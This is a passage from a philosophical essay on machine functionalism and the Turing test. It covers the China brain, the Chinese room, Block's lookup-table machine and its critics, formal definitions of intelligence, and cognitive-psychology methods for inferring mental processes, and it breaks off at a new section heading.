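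Malicki (2021), in *A Formal Analysis of the Concept of Behavioral Individuation of Mental States*, argues that machine functionalism cannot be kept distinct from behaviourism without drawing on something outside it. He proves that for every Turing machine there is a behaviourally equivalent one whose internal states all differ in the behaviour they would lead to. Behaviour here means the successive contents of the machine's tape and the positions of its reading head. To construct the equivalent machine, he finds a state that duplicates another. If no transition leads into the duplicate, he deletes it. Otherwise he redirects one of the transitions into the duplicate so that it leads to the other state, and repeats the process. Applied to the second box, this redirects every transition into state 2 to state 0, and every transition into state 3 to state 1. Deleting states 2 and 3 then leaves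 the first box.

He concludes that if a machine table is all we have to go on, mental states can be reduced to behavioural ones, since we have no reason to prefer the original machine to its slimmed-down equivalent. But he allows that the original might be the correct model of someone's mind, and that further arguments could show this. A functionalist can accept the theorem and look inside the organism for a basis for such arguments, because the theorem limits what behaviour can reveal about mental states without settling what those states are.

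### One state at a time

The simplest version of machine functionalism pairs each type of mental state with one state in the organism's machine table. This is stricter than Putnam's own account of pain, which also mentions the inputs. Block and Fodor (1972) rejected behaviourism and the brain-state theory in *What Psychological States are Not*, and argued that the pairing fails too.

A machine of this kind is in only one state at a time, while a person can simultaneously think about lunch, feel cold and believe that Paris is in France. Suppose there are 20 independent beliefs that a person may or may not hold, including the one about Paris. A single table needs 2^20 = 1,048,576 states to cover the combinations. The belief about Paris is then a feature shared by 524,288 of those states, rather than a state itself. Block and Fodor suggested that a better model would be a set of communicating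 machines running in parallel.

Parallel machines leave two problems unsolved. A machine table lists a finite number of states, but apart from limits of memory and lifespan, a person could believe infinitely many things, such as that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4 and so on. Beliefs also have parts. The belief that it is raining and cold is related to the belief that it is raining, but a list of unrelated states doesn't capture that relation. Sentences raise the same two problems, which linguists solve with rules that build sentences from a fixed vocabulary. Block and Fodor thought that psychology would need similar rules.

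Another objection is that machine tables distinguish states too finely. If one person says "damn" on stubbing a toe and another says "darn", their pains lead to different outputs and so count as different states. Similarly, Block's odd-or-even machine can be compared with one that outputs "Uneven" instead of "Odd". The states that produce "Odd" and "Uneven" differ because their outputs do, and the states that produce "Even" differ because they lead to those differing states. The two machines therefore have no state in common, although their outputs differ by only one word. By the same reasoning, two people with slightly different vocabularies would have no mental states in common.

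These objections leave room for a more flexible functionalism. A machine may have just proved a theorem, for example, even if its table has no state for having done so. Block and Fodor called such a condition a computational state, because it can be defined in terms of inputs, outputs and table states, and they thought mental states might correspond to states of this wider kind. Fodor later developed the idea that the brain contains a language of thought, in which structured expressions serve as beliefs.

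Block and Fodor's remaining objection, which could not be met by improving the machine, concerns qualia, the felt qualities of experiences such as pain or seeing red. Perhaps two people could have the same functional organisation even though red things look to one the way green things look to the other. Block and Fodor thought a functionalist might accept this by saying that pain feels different to different people. But if a state could have the role of pain without any feeling, functionalism would imply that an organism could be in pain while feeling nothing, which they found unacceptable.

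### A nation as a brain

In 1978 Block illustrated that possibility with a body that looks human on the outside but has a hollow head full of little men. Nerves from the sense organs light up bulbs in the head, and buttons there control the nerves that lead to the muscles. A card on the wall shows the current state. Each man handles one square of a machine table that describes some real person, and none of them needs to understand what the body is doing. One man, for example, waits until the card reads G and light 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the card to M.

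In a second version, the government of China asks its citizens, then about a billion people, to do the little men's work for an hour. Two-way radios connect them to each other and to the artificial body, and satellites display the system's current state. The system can have the right organisation even if it runs for only an hour, because its organisation depends on what it would do with other inputs and in other states as well as on what it actually does.

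The system then matches the person it copies in both its input-output profile and the organisation of its internal states, so machine functionalism implies that it has the same mental states. Block thought there was good reason to doubt whether it has any mental states, and especially whether there is anything it is like to be that system. If it has none, functionalism ascribes mental states to things that lack them, which is the same mistake functionalists find in behaviourism.

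If each citizen handles one square, a billion people are too few even for a system with 30 independent yes-or-no features, which has 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, states. This doesn't affect the logic of Block's argument, since he needs only a possible case. But it does mean that people's intuitions about the billion citizens are about something far simpler than a human mind.

Block also considered the objection that the citizens would be too slow. He answered that people might meet intelligent beings so slow that only time-lapse films could reveal their conversations. Putnam's hypothesis had excluded any organism whose parts could feel pain on their own, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single sufferer. Block replied by imagining tiny people who fly spaceships the size of electrons and protons and imitate the behaviour of ordinary matter. A traveller who spent years eating food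 and breathing air made of these ships would gradually come to be made of them too. Since the traveller's brain would go on working as before, Block saw no reason to think the traveller would stop feeling pain.

An obvious reply is that a lump of grey tissue seems no likelier to have feelings than a crowd with radios. Block agreed that intuition is a poor guide here, but said that people know from their own case that brains can have experiences and have no such knowledge about crowds. The crowd's screams and winces are also weak evidence of pain, because a better explanation is that somebody designed the system to imitate a person.

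Block's doubts apply less to thinking than to feeling. He granted that if the little men carried out the operations described by a true scientific psychology, with one storing representations and another comparing them, there would be good reason to regard the system as remembering things. His reason was that every psychological theory true of people would also be true of the system. The case is therefore much stronger against a functionalist theory of pain than against one of understanding.

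### The Chinese room

The best-known argument against a functionalist theory of understanding came two years later. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used the example of a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Because the program contained general information about restaurants, it could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, even though the story never states this. Searle rejected the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands the story, a view he called strong AI. He did not object to using such programs to test psychological theories.

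Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese characters to hand out in response to others, identifying them only by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a "story", another "questions", and what he hands back "answers". In time, the rules and his skill at following them become so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

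The argument has three premises:

1. If running some program were sufficient for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Someone who knows no Chinese could run any such program by following its rules.
3. That person would still not understand Chinese.

It follows that running a program is not enough to understand Chinese. Searle adds that processes in human brains produce understanding. If so, they cannot do it merely by running a program, and any machine that understands must have whatever causal powers enable the brain to understand.

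Searle's argument about the room applies to any program, including the one that best describes a native speaker's own thinking. It is easily mistaken for an objection that the room produces the right answers in the wrong way, but Searle wrote that the possibility of the same inputs and outputs with different formal principles was "not the point at all". He argued that a program works on symbols according to their shapes, and that shapes alone do not give the symbols a meaning. A functionalist can reply to a bad procedure by asking for a better one, but no improvement in the procedure would satisfy Searle.

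The most common reply, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and scratch paper. The whole system runs the program, and the whole system understands Chinese. On this view, premise 3 is true but concerns the wrong thing. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

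This answer assumes that if a man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing that consists of processes in his head can understand it either. But a part can have a property that the whole lacks, and defenders of the reply can say that the man's head now contains two systems, of which only one speaks Chinese. Searle objects that the English-speaking system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which, but the defenders would deny that its knowledge is so limited. His argument is stronger when he says that their only reason for believing in a second understander is that it gives the right answers by way of a program, since the dispute is about whether that is enough. The room therefore does not prove that the system lacks understanding, but the defenders cannot simply cite its right answers as proof that it understands.

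Other critics thought that the room lacked contact with the world. In the robot reply, a computer controls a body with a camera and limbs, so that it can see hamburgers as well as exchange symbols about them. Searle first points out that this reply gives up the claim that a program is sufficient for understanding, since it adds causal relations with the world. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Without his knowing it, some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some that he hands out move the arms, and he still learns no Chinese. The first point is sound. The second again assumes that the man's ignorance settles the matter. Someone who thinks that meaning comes from causal links between symbols and things would say that those links exist whether or not the man knows about them.

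The brain-simulator reply goes further and copies a native Chinese speaker's internal organisation, using a program that simulates every neuron firing in her brain as she reads the story and answers questions. According to the reply, denying that the machine understands would mean denying that the speaker does. Searle remarks that simulating the brain is an odd suggestion from people who had hoped to explain the mind without studying it. He then replaces the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. He argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the two together don't either, because the man could in principle imagine all the pipes in his head and still not understand. Searle concludes that the simulation reproduces the pattern of neuron firings but not the brain's power to cause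 understanding.

That answer depends on comparing understanding to a physical product. A computer simulation of a storm makes nothing wet, and a simulation of lactation produces no milk. But a simulation of someone adding two numbers does produce their sum, at least on the usual view of calculation. Searle would not accept this example, since he says that an adding machine does not understand that its "4" means 4. The dispute is then whether understanding is more like milk or more like a sum, and the Chinese room thought experiment cannot settle that. Searle also does not say which of the brain's causal powers matter. He thought that Martians made of different stuff might have them too, and that whether they did was an empirical question.

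Searle still accepted behaviour as evidence of a mind. When critics asked how he knew that other people understood anything, he replied that his argument was about what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out. He agreed that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be rational to believe it had a mind, as long as nothing more was known about it. He would give up that belief on learning that a formal program accounted for the behaviour, whereas a functionalist would take finding the right program as confirmation.

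## The lookup table that converses, 1956 to 2026

Moore's paper on sealed boxes appeared in *Automata Studies* (1956), edited by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. In their preface, Shannon and McCarthy pointed out a problem with Turing's proposal. One could in principle build a machine that stored a reply, chosen by its designers, for every input it might receive. If the replies were chosen well, the machine would meet Turing's standard but would not fit the usual idea of thinking. They thought that a definition of thinking would have to mention how a machine arrives at its responses. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, identifies this remark as apparently the first sketch of the argument that Block worked out in 1981.

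### Block's machine

Block argues against defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. He arrived at this definition by revising the Turing test to remove the human judge. A judge might reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical, or accept a stupid one out of gullibility, and it would be odd if the nature of intelligence depended on how gullible judges are. For the sake of argument, Block granted the behaviourist that someone could define "sensible" without mentioning minds. The definition requires sensible replies to whatever the other party might have said, as well as to what that party did say, so it concerns the full input-output profile.

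His argument against the definition runs as follows:

1. Only finitely many sequences of sentences are short enough for two people to type to each other in an hour.
2. In some of these sequences, everything the second party types is sensible.
3. A very large and clever team, with enough time and money, could in principle list all the sensible sequences. Block suggests that the team imagine how a particular person would reply, such as his Aunt Bertha.
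4. A simple machine could store the list and use it to converse. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the sequences that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the sequences that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this for an hour.
5. The machine therefore has the capacity that the definition requires.
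6. But the machine has no intelligence at all.
7. So the capacity is not sufficient for intelligence.

Block also describes a version that stores a branching tree with only one reply to each remark at each point in the conversation. If the interrogator could choose between only two remarks at each turn and had three turns, the tree would contain 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 replies.

In McDermott's example, a judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine for the name. The machine answers correctly, but only because someone wrote "Pradeep" at that point in that branch. A judge called Michio would follow a separate branch, where someone had written "Michio" instead. The machine never stores the name as a name. McDermott adds that each stored reply needs a timetable for typing its characters, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge could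 notice if the machine didn't also take longer.

The argument depends on step 6. Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. He compares it to a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end. That person has to hear the questions, whereas the programmers finish their work before the interrogator begins. The machine can therefore reply on its own, unlike the radio, but it is still only a conduit for other people's intelligence. In an online discussion of the argument, Block (2010) compared the machine to a jukebox.

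Block concludes from this that psychologism is true, by which he means that two systems could be exactly alike in what they do and would do, while only one is intelligent, because their internal processing differs. The machine doesn't strictly show this, because its replies need not match those of any real person. Block admits this and suggests imagining that the programmers use a psychological or physiological theory to work out exactly what Aunt Bertha would say. She and the machine would then be input-output equivalent for an hour of typing, although only she would be thinking.

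The argument also extends beyond typing. Block imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. That is no reason to call them unintelligent. But only finitely many pictures of a given size are possible, so only finitely many sequences of them can occur in a given time. If the other senses work similarly, programmers could in principle list a response to every possible history of sensations and put the list in a robot.

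Block denies that psychologism is a prejudice in favour of human brains. He imagines Martians who trade with people, write for human journals and make films people enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work differently from human ones. For instance, one species might draw inferences directly from sentences of its ordinary language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. His argument denies that one kind of processing is intelligent, but it does not require any particular alternative. He also thinks he can make the argument without a full theory of intelligence. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, people could reject it without having a better one.

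### The objections Block expected

Block argues that even if the table machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers, the same need not be true of every program. Programmers could, he says, give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, and what it then did with them would be its own work, just as people's intelligence is their own although their parents helped to produce it. But when the table machine makes a pun, one of the programmers has already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation.

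This reply explains who deserves the credit, but not why the machine is unintelligent. Block says in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, in which case no programmer would have thought of the pun. He says it is unintelligent because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort". The argument therefore depends on the idea that intelligence requires a certain richness of processing, perhaps including the use of abstract principles, and Block admits that he can't say much about what this richness is.

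Another objection is that Block has merely changed the meaning of "intelligent", since people normally judge intelligence by what someone can do. He answers with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves and plays them against the other. The grandmasters are effectively playing each other, so Jones will either win one game and lose the other or draw both. Anyone who learned of the method would stop regarding the games as evidence of his intelligence, without changing what "intelligent" means.

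The story shows that, under the ordinary concept, good performance can mislead. It doesn't show that the table machine's performance misleads, because Jones, like the radio, depends on experts who respond to the game as it happens. Without the grandmasters, he could not play a single good move. The table machine can reply to anything for an hour without help, and someone who believes that intelligence is a capacity may think this difference matters.

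The most common complaint is about the table's size. Block starts from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He assumes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. This gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. The tree version is smaller because it stores only one machine reply at each point in a conversation. If the interrogator types 50 of the 100 sentences, the tree needs about 10^750 replies, which is still impossible to store.

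McDermott reaches a much larger figure by counting the remarks a judge could type. He allows up to 500 characters per remark, drawn mostly from the 10,000 most common words, and estimates that there are about 10^367 possible remarks at each turn. For a conversation of fifty exchanges, he estimates that the tree has about 10^17,500 points, although his own figures work out to 10^18,350.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. He treats the definition as a claim about what intelligence is, so a single conceivable machine with the capacity but without intelligence would refute it. He also asks what evidence could support the definition if it were a scientific hypothesis. He suggests that a smaller machine might be physically possible if it used a vocabulary of 850 words, performed no better than a bored and distracted person, and added some simple conversational tricks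 to a few trees. McDermott objects that nobody has shown how to make the tree much smaller without serious research on language and reasoning, and that a program from such research might no longer be obviously unintelligent.

Another objection is that the test should have no fixed length, so that the programmers could not know how many sentences to prepare for. Block replies that people would also fail a long enough test, since they die. Someone might answer that people could continue for ever if they had unlimited memory and never got tired or bored, just as linguists say people can understand sentences of any length. Block accepts that this probably distinguishes people from his machine. But stating the difference requires separating the mechanisms that process language from those that handle memory and motivation, and a behaviourist cannot refer to such mechanisms in defining intelligence.

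### A ban on brute force

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a more limited repair. The artificial intelligence researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Dennett amended the definition of intelligence to the capacity to give sensible replies in a way that avoids such an explosion, which excludes the table machine.

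Block replies that anyone who accepts this amendment has already accepted psychologism. One of the odd-or-even machines uses a table of 2^64 stored answers and the other uses a single flipping bit, yet they give the same output for every 64-bit string. The ban on exponential methods excludes the first machine and allows the second, so it must concern how a system produces its outputs. This is a weak requirement on processing, but Block's thesis is only that some such requirement exists.

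Block also finds the amendment ambiguous. If it means that an intelligent system must avoid exponential methods altogether, people may fail the test, because human thinking may also use methods that would explode on longer problems. If it means only that the system must postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of the table machine might pass a test of reasonable length. Block also calls the amendment ad hoc, but Shieber disagrees. He notes that the table machine's storage grows exponentially, not its search time, and that a ban on exponential storage is a precise way of saying that the machine must not have memorised its answers. Excluding memorisation is not arbitrary, because memorisation is what made the machine seem stupid.

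To show that the ban would not be enough, Block describes a computer that starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in someone's body. It calculates how the particles would move when light from a screen reached the person's eyes, and so what the person's fingers would type. An hour's conversation and a year's would need the same equations, so longer conversations need not cause an exponential explosion. Block thinks this machine is arguably unintelligent too, because even when it imitates someone doing philosophy, it is only computing the paths of particles.

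The particle machine is a much weaker example than the table, because its calculation represents every change in the person's brain and how each one leads to the next. A functionalist therefore has good reason to say that it reproduces the person's thinking. Block says in a footnote that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent, and that others are not because the causal relations among their states do not mirror those among ours. The table clearly lacks such relations, but it is hard to say whether the particle machine does too. Shieber reports that Block acknowledged to him in 2002 that his original claim about such simulations went too far.

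### Is the table really unintelligent?

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, challenges the conceptual argument itself. He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism, and cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

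If Ben-Yami is right, the machine must behave differently from an intelligent speaker in some way. One possible difference is that it can't discuss anything that happened after its programmers finished. Block had considered this and replied that Robinson Crusoe would still be intelligent after twenty-five years without news. The proposal also has trouble with Block's robot version, whose table has an entry for every possible history of sensations, including the sight of today's rain. If the robot's full input-output mapping matches a person's, their behaviour can differ only if behaviour includes more than that mapping. It might include how a speaker learned to use words, or what the words refer to. An account of that kind could avoid psychologism, but it would give up the claim that the mapping settles whether a system is intelligent.

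McDermott instead asks why people are so sure that the machine is stupid. He thinks many of them imagine a clerk who looks up answers without understanding them. A textbook by the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, for example, compares the machine to someone who can find square roots only by using a table. McDermott thinks it is a mistake to treat the lookup routine as the thinker, because a person should be compared with the whole table.

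He then describes another way the table could arise. Compilers, which translate software into a form that a computer can run, often make the software faster by "unrolling" a loop, which means replacing an instruction to repeat a step with several copies of the step. The bit-flipping machine's program repeats one step for each bit of input: flip the stored bit if the input is 1. For strings of two bits, one can write the step out twice, then write out every case separately: 00 gives no, 01 gives yes, 10 gives yes, 11 gives no. The result is the complete table, and neither change affects any output.

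McDermott applies the same method to an imaginary program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. The program repeatedly reads a remark, updates its store of knowledge and replies. It can repeat this loop only a limited number of times in an hour, so someone could unroll the loop and write out every case until only the table remained. McDermott argues that the original program would have whatever mental states Aunt Bertha has, with the possible exception of conscious experience. He finds no plausible step at which the program would lose its intelligence, so he concludes that nobody can dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table is intelligent.

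The argument assumes that a computational model of a person could think. McDermott says that without this assumption there would be little point in discussing whether computers could pass the test. A defender of Block can accept the assumption and still reject the conclusion. Each step preserves the program's outputs but removes some of its internal organisation, which Block claims matters. Even if no single step destroys intelligence, the whole series might, just as someone can go bald without the loss of any one hair making the difference.

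A second difficulty is that the thinking may happen before the table exists. To replace part of the program with a finished reply, the table's builder has to work out what the program would have said at that point. Completing the table therefore means carrying out the program's computation in advance for every possible conversation. If that computation amounts to thinking, the finished table would again be a record of thinking, this time done by a program instead of a team of people.

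McDermott cannot easily accept that result, because he argues that a table written by human actors would be illegitimate. An actor who answers the judge live is plainly cheating. Suppose instead that a crowd of actors prepares replies to every remark the judge might make next, then that they prepare two turns ahead, and eventually that they prepare the whole hour in advance. McDermott sees no length of delay at which the judge stops conversing with the actors and begins conversing with a machine. Block can answer that when the actors prepare everything in advance, nothing the judge says reaches them. But anyone who accepts McDermott's reasoning about the actors should probably also apply it to the program that generated the table. His argument weakens the intuition that the table is obviously stupid, but it does not show that the table is intelligent.

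### How long a real table could last

Other critics set aside the conceptual possibility and ask what a good conversation would show about a machine that could actually exist. Levesque (2009) takes up this question in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, using the much simpler task of addition. He is responding to Searle, who had answered the systems reply by imagining that he memorised the Chinese room's whole rulebook and still did not understand Chinese. In Levesque's "summation room", a person who cannot add uses a book to find the sums of lists of twenty ten-digit numbers.

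A book that listed the answers would need an entry for each possible list. There are 10^10 ten-digit strings, so there are (10^10)^20 = 10^200 lists of twenty, and a book with that many entries could not fit in the universe. A book that did fit would have to contain some shorter method, such as the sums of single digits and rules for carrying. Someone who had memorised that method and could apply it to any list would know how to add. Levesque concludes that even in this simple room nobody could produce the required behaviour without the appropriate mental qualities.

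The example shows that Searle cannot take for granted a rulebook that someone could memorise and use perfectly without gaining the relevant ability. It is less clear that this ability amounts to understanding, because a person might follow the rules for carrying without realising that the marks stand for quantities. Searle says something similar about the man and the Chinese characters. The example fails as a conceptual argument against Block, because a universe large enough to hold the book is conceivable. But it does support inferring that a system which gets sums right is using something better than a table.

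In a 2007 paper, Shieber makes the same kind of inference about conversation. He accepts Block's point that passing a Turing test does not logically entail intelligence, but argues that passing can give overwhelming evidence of the internal property that Block thinks is missing. His model is the interactive proof, a method from computer science in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering unpredictable questions.

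In Shieber's example, Peter claims that two large networks of dots and lines are different, not the same network with its dots rearranged. Victoria cannot check this herself. She secretly chooses one of the networks, scrambles its dots and asks Peter which one it was. If the networks are different, he can work it out. If they are the same, he can only guess, and will be right half the time. His chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. Victoria never gets a proof in the usual sense, but by repeating the test she can make her chance of being wrong as small as she likes.

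The judge in a Turing test can similarly draw a conclusion about replies the machine never gave. Suppose a machine would reply sensibly to at most half of all possible sequences of remarks. If the judge tries *k* sequences at random, the chance that the machine replies sensibly to more than three-quarters of them is less than e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. If a machine does reply sensibly to more than three-quarters of a large random sample, the judge can therefore conclude, with a very small risk of error, that it could handle at least half of everything the judge might have said.

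A machine that relied on memorised answers would need to store replies to all of those sequences, and the storage required doubles with each extra bit of conversation. Shieber generously estimates that the universe could store at most 10^200 bits. Since 10^200 is about 2^665, the stored replies would cover about 665 bits of conversation, or about 40 seconds at roughly five bits per English word and 200 words per minute. Even if the universe could store 10^1200 bits, the limit would be only about four minutes.

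Shieber also rejects Block's suggestion that a table might fit inside something the size of a human head if matter were infinitely divisible. According to the holographic principle in physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, so dividing the matter inside more finely would not increase its capacity.

The limit is tighter when retrieval time is included. If the machine's storage filled the universe, most of it would be billions of light years away, too far for a signal to arrive in time. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) calculates that the longest test a memorising machine could pass lasts about 27 seconds, or about 18 seconds under the limit based on surface area. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre could pass a test of less than six seconds.

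These figures depend on a judge who may ask about anything and who samples the possible conversations widely. A machine with stored replies to the most common openings would do better against judges who rarely tried others. The argument also rules out only machines that memorise replies. Some other unintelligent method might need much less storage, and Shieber says that he has answered Block's argument but has not proved that the Turing test is a sufficient criterion of intelligence. The result still matters for the evidential question, because it shows that a judge who sees only typed replies can learn that the machine does not consist of a table covering every conversation.

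In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that the table also creates a problem for people who think no computer could pass the test. For a conversation of any fixed length, a program that would pass exists as a mathematical object, because the table is such a program. Sceptics must therefore claim either that no program of feasible size could pass or that passing is not enough for a mind.

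A table's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, while a practical program has to grow much more slowly, such as with the square or cube of the length. Aaronson considers whether this difference makes the table mindless. If so, the boundary between feasible and exponential growth would have metaphysical significance, because a compact program with exactly the same outputs as the table could have a mind. He finds the idea interesting but declines to endorse it. The idea doesn't need that commitment if it is only about what counts as evidence of intelligence. If it is about what intelligence is, it is a version of the amendment that Block discussed. It then also faces the problem that a table for a one-hour conversation has a fixed size, and has a rate of growth only when compared with tables for longer conversations.

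### Two formulas

Attempts to define intelligence mathematically have to take a position on the table. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) treats an agent as a mapping from the history of everything it has observed and done to its next action. The agent interacts with an environment that gives it observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter define the intelligence of an agent π as

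Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Simple environments therefore count for more. One that takes a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent gets a high score if it does well in many environments, especially simple ones.

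The formula has no term for what happens inside the agent. If a table gives the same action as a learning program after every history, the two have the same expected reward in every environment, so they get the same score. A finite table will eventually run out of entries and may then lose rewards, but this is a difference in the mapping, and any other system that failed in the same way would get the same lower score. The definition is therefore an instance of the position Block attacked. His example counts against it if Legg and Hutter's score is meant to capture the ordinary concept of intelligence, but not if the score is meant only to measure how successfully an agent can act.

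Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, includes the size of the system. For a system S, Choi defines what he calls intelligence density as

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S),

where C(S) is the length of a complete description of the system, including its program and stored data. N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to describe the other more briefly.

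A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about seven bits each. Its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. Long multiplication needs that table plus, by Choi's estimate, about 100 bits of rules. It can multiply any two *n*-digit numbers, so its density is about 6.6*n*/800, which grows without limit as *n* increases. Choi says a system "knows" a domain if it can produce ever more independent outputs as the domain grows while its description stays the same length.

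Choi imagines a conversational table that stores one reply for each possible 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words. There are 10^400 such conversations, and at about 1,300 bits per reply the table takes up about 10^403 bits. Dividing the base-2 logarithm of 10^400, about 1,300, by the table's size gives a density of about 10^−400. A compact program that gave the same replies would have a far higher density. Since two input-output equivalent systems can have different densities, Choi's definition is psychologistic in Block's sense, even though it refers only to the length of a system's description and not to its thoughts.

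Choi also argues that no finite table could pass an unrestricted test in Chinese, because the judge could ask for the product of any two numbers, and there are infinitely many such pairs. This argument does not affect Block's original machine, since only finitely many numbers are short enough to type in an hour. For an hour-long test, Choi's case against the table depends on its enormous size.

Dividing by size captures part of what seems wrong with the table, but the definition has some strange results. By this definition, a circuit that adds two numbers of a fixed length does not "know" addition, because a circuit for longer numbers would need more parts. A system could also have a high density and still give wrong answers, because Choi treats correctness as a separate matter that depends on the domain.

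The bit-flipping machine is a harder case for the definition. It can process strings of any length by repeating one short rule, which Choi elsewhere treats as equivalent to knowing. But it outputs only yes or no, so N(S) is 2 however long the strings become. Its density never increases, so by the definition it does not know whether a number is odd or even. It does score far higher than the table of 2^64 answers, as one would expect. But the formula measures the variety of a system's outputs as well as the economy of its method, so a system with a general method can still fail if its question has only two possible answers.

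## Same answers, different process: tests from cognitive psychology, 1968 to 2026

Choi's formula compares systems by the length of their descriptions. Psychologists can measure people's answers, but they usually want to know the specific process that produced them. In "The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation" (1968), the philosopher Jerry Fodor described what an explanation of that process would look like, starting with a deliberately crude example in which a little man lives in the head of anyone who can tie their shoes. When the person wants to tie them, the little man fetches a book called *Tying One's Shoes* and presses a button for each instruction in it.

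Ryle's regress seems to apply here, because the little man must know how to follow instructions. Fodor answered by breaking each instruction into smaller ones, until each calls for something the nervous system can perform only as a whole. The explanation then no longer needs a little man to read the book. It needs only a list of elementary operations, and that list has to explain how people tie their laces.

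Fodor's *Psychological Explanation* (1968) divides the work of explaining behavior into two phases. Psychologists first identify internal states and processes by what they do, much as a mechanic might say that an engine must contain something that lifts its valves. They then find the mechanism, which in the engine might be a camshaft.

David Marr's *Vision*, published in 1982 after his death, separates three levels of explanation, and one of his examples is a cash register. At the top level, which Marr called computational, a theory states what the machine does and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, splitting them into two piles should not change the total, and a refund should cancel a purchase. These expectations explain why a register shouldn't multiply the prices. They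 don't quite define addition, though Marr thought they did, because a register whose total went back to zero after £99.99 would also satisfy them all.

The second level covers how the machine represents numbers and which algorithm it uses, such as adding decimal digits from right to left and carrying. The third level is the hardware. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the register on very different hardware. Marr's top level includes the input-output mapping and also the reason for it, which a list of inputs and outputs leaves out.

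Zenon Pylyshyn's *Computation and Cognition* (1984) set a standard for computer models of people. As Dawson (2013) explains in *Mind, Body, World*, Pylyshyn called a model weakly equivalent to a person if it computes the same input-output function. A model is strongly equivalent if it also uses the same algorithm and has the same architecture, meaning the same basic operations.

The condition about architecture helps with the difficulty over Euclid's method. Whether dividing 21 by 6 is one step or several depends on whether division is one of the system's basic operations. For Pylyshyn, psychologists have to discover which operations are basic in a person rather than choose a level of detail themselves.

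### Inferring a process from outside

Psychologists can rarely observe the algorithm a person uses, so they look for its side effects. Dawson describes three kinds of evidence: intermediate steps, the relative difficulty of problems, and errors.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked people to think aloud as they solved puzzles, so that they could study the intermediate steps. In one puzzle, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. The right-hand column gives T = 0 with 1 to carry. The next column is then L + L + 1, so R must be odd. One person took twenty minutes and 2,186 words to solve it. Newell and Simon turned the transcript into a chart of 238 states of knowledge, such as knowing that R is odd. Their program, which had only 14 rules, accounted for 75 to 80% of the chart, whereas a program that just printed the solution would have matched the person's answer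 but none of the intermediate steps.

Errors can be just as informative. The player in Turing's sample conversation answered 105,621 instead of 105,721. Someone adding column by column would get that answer by forgetting to carry from the tens to the hundreds, whereas a misprint in a table of sums could have changed any digit.

An animal that has learned to find food in one corner of a rectangular enclosure often goes to the diagonally opposite corner by mistake, where the long and short walls meet in the same way. Some animals still do this when a distinctive wall marks the correct corner, which suggests they rely on the shape of the enclosure even when they don't need to.

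Pylyshyn added a test for whether something belongs to the architecture. If a change in beliefs alters a performance in a way that makes sense given the new beliefs, he concluded, the performance is not due to architecture alone. He called such a process cognitively penetrable. The Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, persists despite a change in belief. Two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them.

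### Scanning a memory for digits

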